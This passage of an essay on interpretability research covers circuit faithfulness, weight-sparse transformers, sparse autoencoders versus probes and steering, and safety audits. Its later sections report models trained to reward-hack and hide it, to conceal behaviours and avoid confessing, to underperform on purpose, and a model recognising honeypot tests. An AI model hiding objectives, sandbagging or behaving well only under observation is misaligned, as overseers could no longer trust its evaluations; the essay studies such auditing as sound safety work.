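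They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct answer's score. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But it did much worse on completeness, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit in several ways. The score rose when they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads, and fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of an average over many. In the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the right name's lead over the wrong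 one was larger in the circuit than in the whole model. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the lead in the whole model was almost zero and the score is calculated by dividing by it.

Miller and colleagues see the ablation as something that helps define the task, and they don't conclude that the scores are worthless. Setting activations to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes has to compute this too. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They also looked at tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, which meant the right circuits were known. Automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of these circuits, but all three methods recovered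 them perfectly once the right circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, avoids judging a circuit at a single, arbitrary size by measuring faithfulness at many sizes and scoring the area under the resulting curve. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports faithfulness at different circuit sizes for IOI, comparing a standard model with one that had adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs. These figures bear directly on whether complete understanding is realistic. The table shows how many connections, or edges, a circuit needs to reach each level of faithfulness.

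| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the standard model, the step from 85% to 95% takes sixteen times as many edges. This fits the long tail of messy heuristics that Google DeepMind's team suspects in networks generally. But the other model needs only twice as many edges for the same step. One task and one pair of models are weak evidence, but they suggest that the length of the tail depends on the network's training as well as its task.

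### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, to make the networks less tangled from the start. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to just a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

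The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when they froze everything else at its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

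The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head responds if the average is high enough to indicate that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues noticed that brackets make up a smaller share of the text in a long list, so the average drops and the model should wrongly close only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which have no sparsity constraint. These results support the explanation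 better than the circuit's small size does, because they confirm a predicted failure that the researchers hadn't used to develop the explanation.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with the one for IOI, which consists of more than two dozen whole heads with 64 channels each and leaves out the MLP layers. His team uses about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour that he considers roughly as complex. He concedes that the comparison is a little awkward, because Wang's team had to work with GPT-2 Small as it was, while his own team built networks to be understood.

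A bigger gap remains between these results and a complete account. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, each taking about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. Even in these circuits, the parts also do other things. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. For the bracket circuit, the six channels in the explanation have 283 edges, and components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. So the researchers know what these parts do when the model closes a bracket, but not everything else they do, which a complete account would have to include.

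Gao also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. A more encouraging follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The fraction is larger still if zero weights are counted, but those are easy to explain.

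Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but the researchers haven't kept the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect networks of this kind ever to compete with the best models. They would like to build readable ones up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and see whether patterns in their circuits also appear in frontier models.

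### Explaining models as they are

Researchers who want to explain an existing model have to find readable parts in it after training. They usually describe its activations with features from a dictionary, as a sparse autoencoder does. But the circuits built by connecting these features can be too large for anyone to read. According to Gao and colleagues, one of the main attempts to build such circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour.

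The SAE's error term e, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, causes a different problem, because later layers can still use it. Researchers can keep the error in the circuit, which then works but is partly unexplained, or leave it out and explain a slightly different and usually worse model. A larger dictionary reduces the error but adds more features to explain. The error hardly matters for finding one interesting feature, but it undermines a claim like Olah's "never", because nobody knows what the error contains.

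Anthropic presented *attribution graphs* in 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and a companion methods paper. They are the best-known attempt to trace circuits in a model that people use. The graphs rely on *transcoders*, which are like SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of several later layers. The researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and run the model on one prompt. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the effect of each feature on the next is linear, so they can calculate and graph how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer.

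Gao and colleagues credit the method with producing circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, which weight-sparse training can't do. They also point out that, because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph doesn't fully explain why a head attended where it did. That was half of the explanation in the IOI circuit, and later work makes some progress on it. The connections between features are also too noisy to read off once for the whole model, so researchers have to compute a new graph for each prompt. Such a graph can be very useful for investigating a single incident, but it doesn't describe the model as a whole, and some of what it contains may come from the transcoders rather than the model they imitate. Gao counts the approach as ambitious work that gives up some rigour to reach frontier models.

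*Parameter decomposition* avoids dictionaries of activations and takes apart the weights themselves. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), write a network's weights as a sum

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

and search for simple components of which only a few matter for any given input. A component would then be a piece of the network's machinery, such as whatever it uses to recall one kind of fact. The attraction is that the components should add up to the real network, with no separate model to imitate it and nothing left over. Gao calls it a promising alternative way to make the interactions between weights and activations sparse. Whether anyone can do it for a large model, and whether people could understand the pieces, is still open.

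Gao and colleagues have also tried to connect their sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In a test with two four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Like other steering results, these are weak evidence that the dense model normally computes the answer the same way the sparse one does.

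AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted. The network for modular addition has about 226,000 weights, based on the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report, which is some 150 times as many. So a small number of weights isn't what made that network understandable. It helped more that its solution was mathematics people already knew. A few months of hard work might be enough to interpret the AlgZoo models. But if models this small remain uninterpreted for long, it will be difficult to argue that scale is the only obstacle to understanding larger ones.

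### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the matches that occur by chance among thousands of measurements.

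The paper reports a similar result for language models. When an untrained version of BERT with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe can predict better than chance whether a sentence is positive. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, and the probe learns from the words. Other researchers have found plausible SAE features in random transformers, and circuits in random networks.

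A comparison with a randomised network catches many of these mistakes, and it is cheap. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a result at the usual 5% level, because if the real network beats all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21. The paper considers this a low bar, however, and thinks the deeper problem is *identifiability*. A question is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer. To make this precise for interpretability, the paper describes an explanation by how well it answers a set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if one changed a particular activation. If D measures the error on a question q, then an explanation e has the average error

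L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

The task of explaining a network's behaviour is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the smallest error. For circuits, the permitted explanations are all the subgraphs of the network, and each is tested by ablating everything outside it. Often many subgraphs do equally well. Exhaustive searches of toy networks found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and many remained after researchers kept only the circuits that were both faithful and as small as possible.

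This can have two causes. One is that the explanation is *underspecified*, meaning that the data fit more than one explanation. This is the usual problem with SAEs. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failings of SAEs, where two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries. They also list splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several. Anyone who wants to check a complete list of features, as Olah hopes to, would first have to explain which list is right.

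Or the behaviour may be *overdetermined*, when a network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce it. The backup name movers are an example, and the paper refers to similar findings in other work as the "hydra effect". Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help here, because choosing the smallest circuit means picking one mechanism and leaving out others that the network really contains.

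Explanations that agree on every test so far can make different predictions about new inputs. This is a problem for ambitious interpretability in particular, because a claim like "this model will never deceive its users" must hold on new inputs. Pragmatic projects depend less on which explanation is true, as long as the one they use works on the task.

A true account may still be possible despite the paper's result. Identifiability depends on the tests as well as the network, and more varied interventions can rule out explanations that simple ablation can't. Researchers are much better placed here than neuroscientists, since they can read every weight and repeat any experiment as often as they like. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic structure of the weights, the activity of single neurons and the effects of ablation all pointed to the same algorithm. There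 is also some evidence that the small weight-sparse circuits aren't just a product of the search method, since circuits found by the same search in a dense model need 16 times as many edges. Both explanations were tested in more than one way, though neither study rules out every rival explanation.

### What would change people's minds

Gao thinks the field has made a lot of progress, and on his own examples he is right. Between 2022 and 2025, the explanation of a simple behaviour shrank from two dozen attention heads to something that fits in a small diagram, and the test it had to pass became somewhat stricter. Sceptics can accept this and still object that the behaviours stayed simple while the models that matter became far more complicated. Explaining 20 small choices in Python code gives little evidence of how much of the remaining behaviour could be explained the same way.

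Both sides should take an interest in Gao's interpretable GPT-1. It would be the first readable model with general skill at language and would test whether the parts that nobody selected for their simplicity also make sense. To be convincing, it would need explanations for components picked at random, a good score on something like causal scrubbing over ordinary text, and a check that different explanations don't do just as well. Success would make it hard to claim that language models are too messy for people to understand in detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott could still say that a far larger model has far more exceptions, and Google DeepMind's team would want to know what the result could be used for, but they would have a much weaker case for calling the goal unreachable.

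The evidence could also go against Gao. One commenter on his essay wants to return to one-layer models and understand them fully before moving on to two layers and then four. If that plan stalls early, or if a serious effort fails to explain models as small as those in AlgZoo, there would be little reason to expect success with GPT-1. It would also count against Gao if circuits kept growing much faster than the models' abilities, or if scores on his strictest tests were still zero after several more years. His own team's paper says that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and that this would limit the promise of ambitious interpretability as a whole.

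The team also proposes a less ambitious use of its method. Researchers could train a sparse model, with bridges, to match a frontier model only where the frontier model refuses requests, pursues goals or deceives someone. This would take much less computation than explaining the frontier model on all its training text, and the result could support a developer's argument that a model is safe to release. The explanation would be partial, and its value would depend on whether the researchers had chosen the right behaviors to explain.

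## Do tools from fundamental research beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders are the best test so far of Segerie's prediction that simpler methods would usually work better. They came out of fundamental research on superposition, and researchers have since compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks such as recognising harmful requests, steering a model's answers and removing dangerous knowledge.

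In an early test from 2024, Eoin Farrell and others tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by holding the related SAE latents at fixed values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that this worked less well than the baselines.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained why it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests, including those that use a *jailbreak*, wording that gets a model to comply when it would normally refuse. They were most interested in prompts that were *out of distribution*, or unlike the training examples, because a useful detector has to work on new jailbreaks.

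They expected SAEs to have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training data. If each SAE latent represents one concept, a probe that can use only a few latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included several jailbreaks and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful. On these, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents was nearly perfect on new prompts of the kinds it was trained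 on but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that an SAE's reconstruction loses some information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. A test on only familiar prompts would therefore have missed most of the drop.

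The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The baseline, a linear probe, scored 0.999, so SAEs could at best match it, although the team would have counted a close result using a different method as a success. The team had also used SAEs to clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before they trained the final probes. Without this SAE-assisted cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the differences too and done worse out of distribution.

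### A wider test of probes

Kantamneni and colleagues asked the same question across 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B, and repeated some of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network.

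Anyone who tries enough SAEs on a test set will find one that wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who uses whichever does best on a separate validation set. The value of adding SAE probes to the quiver is then

AUC(choice from baselines and SAE probes) − AUC(choice from baselines alone)

measured on test data that played no part in the choice. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse.

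That wasn't very surprising, because a probe with enough data has little need for help. So the researchers made the problems harder. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. They found no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. (With flipped labels, the validation set is unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

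SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, even though it was accurate for the texts that people had looked at.

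Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes at recognising biology-related misuse. They had used each latent's highest value across the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers worked hard on a baseline.

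The researchers found little sign that newer SAEs work better than older ones. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later ones did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### AxBench

A tool that can detect a concept may not be able to control it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each model, taken from the public labels of SAE latents. For each concept, methods that learn from examples could train on 72 texts that contained it, written by another language model, and 72 that didn't.

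For detection, the test included difficult cases in which a related word appears in a different sense. For steering, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and writing fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

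which is zero if any of the three is zero. A model that goes on about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the instruction therefore gets nothing. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
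| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the latent that has the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, by examples | Uses the latent that best fits the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns to classify activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
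| Bag of words | Counts words | 0.914 | – |

SAE latents chosen by their labels did much worse at detection than a method that only counts words. But their score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when they were chosen using the same training texts as the other methods. So most of the gap came from bad labels or a bad choice of latent, and the dictionary usually contained a suitable one. The remaining gap to a probe is small, but the SAE now needs labelled examples too, which removes its main attraction. Wu and colleagues add that the supervised methods take much less compute to train.

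Choosing latents by examples didn't help with steering, and the linear probe, which had done so well at recognising harmful intent, steered even worse than the SAEs. A direction that predicts a concept well doesn't necessarily produce it. Prompting beat every other method, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model, where prompting scored about 1.07. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, scored nearly as well as prompting at one layer of the small model but far worse on the large one.

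Asking a chatbot to talk about baseball is therefore the better way to make it do so. The result is less relevant when asking doesn't work. For example, telling a model that there is no test doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting one. But SAEs weren't the best method in that situation either. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best.

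### Attempts to improve SAE steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. People usually label a latent by the text that activates it, but that text can be quite different from what the latent makes the model write. For example, strongly increasing a latent that responds to the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Another latent, whose activating text had no such connection with its effect, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

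They therefore calculate an *output score* for each latent. They use the model's final matrix to find the tokens that the latent's direction favours, then give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," increase the latent strongly, and check whether those tokens become likely. This takes one forward pass and no labelled data. Latents with high scores are mostly in later layers, and few latents both respond to a concept and make the model produce it.

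Arad and colleagues got 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of the 9B model by keeping only latents with high output scores. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07 on both. Arad and colleagues describe their result as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter. The filter itself therefore improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2, and the rest must come from other differences between the experiments. The filtered scores also seem to be averages over only the concepts left after filtering, while the scores of the other methods cover all the concepts. If so, the comparison favors the filtered SAEs, because it leaves out concepts on which they would have done badly.

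A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They used posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. After also filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these latents steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The filter made only a modest difference, so better labels apparently accounted for most of the improvement. This supports Wu and colleagues' own suspicion that poor automatic labels partly caused the low scores.

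But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from the original benchmark and didn't run LoRA on their new concepts. Prompting also improved on these concepts, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than many SAE labels, and LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still beat the SAEs, which Jørgensen and Hansen don't find surprising, since developers train models to respond to prompts. They call steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, and think it is mainly valuable in research, where people can use it to test whether a latent's label is right.

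More recent work still concentrates on finding the right latents. The experiments in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggest that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour, which are the usual choice, aren't the best ones for steering. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe worked about equally well, so the simpler method can help to choose among an SAE's latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) offer preliminary evidence that how crowded a latent's part of the dictionary is partly predicts how hard the latent will be to steer with, before the model is run. On Qwen3-8B, this predicted only whether a latent could steer the model, not how strong the steering had to be. Such shortcuts could reduce the computation SAE steering needs and make it more reliable, but they are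 far from making it better than a prompt.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tests, the researchers named a concept first and then tested methods for detecting, producing or removing it. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues say they think this is why SAEs lost. People can collect examples of a known concept and train a probe on them, but they can't label examples of a concept they haven't found yet. SAEs don't need labels, so they can be used to look for such concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern known concepts, while the positive results in their survey come from discovering unknown ones. They suggest using SAEs to find hidden causes of bias in a model's outputs, or unsuspected predictors of people's health.

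Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion from its own work. It considers SAEs powerful for discovery, citing examples such as the entity-recognition latents that Ferrando and colleagues found by chance and a model's hidden goal that researchers extracted in an audit. But it advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset instead.

The distinction fits most of the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues mention an exception, in which SAEs beat baselines on a known concept. The SAEs were better at stopping a model from writing *regular expressions*, a notation for text patterns, when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues consider the case somewhat contrived, because the concept is so simple that an SAE can easily have a latent for it.

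Even if we accept the distinction, SAEs may not be the best tool for discovery. When they find something unexpected, a simpler method might have found it too. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this for two such discoveries.

One case study used a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often didn't match the labels, and on inspection many of the mismatches were labelling errors. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences using ordinary logistic regression. But when they tested the classifiers on sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression learned from the bad labels and the SAE was trained without labels. This is a real advantage for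 the SAE, although the two methods were about equally accurate on the dataset as a whole.

The other discovery concerned a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. An SAE latent that mainly responds to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers then noticed that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. To test whether they needed the SAE to find this flaw, they ran a logistic-regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. The probe was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw.

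Researchers can also use a probe for discovery by training it and then investigating what it learned. They must already have two sets of texts to compare, and the probe produces one direction that may mix several patterns. An SAE lists the patterns separately, and public SAEs often come with readable labels. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed their question-mark problem with probes alone, though they think Kantamneni and colleagues' method would probably have worked. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed. If the flaw is in the data, an SAE for a smaller public model may reveal it.

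There is therefore better evidence for using SAEs for discovery than for detection or steering, but it includes few fair comparisons between tools. In a good comparison, organizers would hide a flaw in a model or dataset, give teams different tools and equal time, and count how many teams find it. The hidden-goal audit came close to this, and ordinary semantic search was a good baseline there too.

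### Where the simpler methods came from

Some of the simpler methods also came from fundamental research, so the comparison is partly between older and newer fundamental research. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to a series of studies, mostly from 2015 to 2019, in which researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. The researchers wanted to know what networks learn about language. Steering vectors also come from research on how networks represent concepts. SAEs have a longer history than probes, building on decades of work on *sparse coding*, which represents data as combinations of a few elements from a large set.

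The same is true of LoReFT, the runner-up at steering in AxBench. Orgad and colleagues report that interpretability findings inspired representation fine-tuning, the family of methods it belongs to. (Some researchers worked on both AxBench and LoReFT.) LoReFT beat LoRA, a standard method in ordinary machine learning. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT among the fine-tuning baselines, so a reader who sees only that baselines beat interpretability could miss that interpretability inspired one of them.

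Segerie's prediction was therefore more accurate for steering than for detection. Prompting worked best for steering, and it doesn't rely on the study of activations. The best detection methods all read activations, and they did slightly better than asking a language model. They also need little compute, since a probe needs only one multiplication and a sum over activations that the model computes anyway. Smith and colleagues had expected a task as subtle as detecting harmful intent to be harder, and afterwards thought that developers could already use linear probes to monitor frontier models.

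This supports basic research on representations, but not necessarily reverse-engineering. Someone can train a probe without a circuit, a dictionary of features or any theory of how the model computes its answer. Some products of reverse-engineering also can't be compared with simpler methods in this way. MIB covers methods for finding circuits and for locating the internal variables that a model computes with, and prompting can't do either. A benchmark of this kind can identify the best interpretability method for a task, but whether the task is worth doing has to be shown separately.

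### What a lost comparison shows

If a probe beats an SAE at detecting harmful intent, the SAE isn't the best tool for that task, but networks may still store features in superposition. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations of their result, none of which requires the theory of superposition to be false. Harmful intent may be a vague mixture of many concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some of them. Or they may also have latents for accidental patterns, in which case a probe limited to a few latents won't necessarily use the meaningful ones. The researchers are no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise think that access to a model's true features might improve a probe only a little.

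*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data made from features the researchers had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. Three of the four leading SAE designs tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE's failure to find features in a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have them.

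The success of linear probes supports a different part of the theory, that networks represent many concepts as directions. If a probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly in unfamiliar prompts, a direction in the model's activations carries that information, whether or not the model uses it.

The losses count against stronger claims about SAEs. If an SAE's latents were the concepts the model works with, the one for living rooms would probably have responded to more than the English phrase. This matters a lot for Olah's plan to check a complete list of features, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still be a poor list of the model's features. It matters much less to someone who wants a few ideas about why a model misbehaved and will test them by other means.

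The record also suggests that the field put too much effort into SAEs. Smith and colleagues don't think any single negative result should change people's minds much, because researchers can easily pick a task that doesn't suit the tool. But they argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines. They want future work to study why SAEs fail on particular tasks instead of further improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They were encouraged by *Matryoshka SAEs*, a fairly small change to the training objective that seems to reduce some of the known faults. They warn, however, that it is extremely hard to tell which of the remaining faults are fundamental.

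## What safety work has achieved with partial understanding

Google DeepMind's post on pragmatic interpretability opens with an example of safety work where "partial understanding sufficed". Researchers at Anthropic changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests without knowing much about how the behaviour arose. It's a good example, but it's hard to say how well the method worked because nobody knows how the model would have acted if it had believed the tests were real situations. Audits of models with a planted flaw are easier to judge, because the people who planted the flaw know what the audit should find.

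### Audits with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic organised an *auditing game*. They fine-tuned a model to pursue a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it.

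People can sometimes discover a concealed objective long before they can explain the whole model. But this evidence comes from one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. The teams may also have had an easier search than they would with a model that had developed its objective in ordinary training. Marks's team planted the objective with *synthetic documents*, invented texts that describe a model's behaviour, and other researchers later found that simple interpretability techniques can reveal what some models of this kind were fine-tuned on.

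*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check how much the training method matters. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some copies learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents, others from chat transcripts that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess by showing it evasive answers to imitate. For some, they also penalised confessions, which worked better. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, making 56 models in total.

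The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it wrote down ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box:

- letting the model continue raw text without the chat format (58.0%)
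- making it write the user's next message instead of its own (53.2%)
- forcing the opening words of its answer (51.6%)

In all three, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat.

The five white-box tools gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger training. SAEs helped little on average with any type of model. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

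The objection to the auditing game looks justified. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, but in only 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In some cases, though, the SAE helped much more than it did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI governance. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The SAE turned up a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive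 programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*. Their scores reflect how well Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, used each tool, and a better investigator might get more out of the same evidence.

In another auditing game, from 2025, black-box methods weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

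### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran it on 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model didn't misbehave in any of them, but in more than 80% its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Its good behavior may therefore have been limited to situations it identified as tests.

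The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misbehaviour, several of the features that had grown most during training concerned fake or fictional content. In the honeypots, they measured this growth on the prompts alone, so the features weren't just a by-product of what the model wrote about tests.

Next they assembled 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they took the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector separately, at every token, and tuned the strength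 by hand so that the effect was large but the text stayed coherent.

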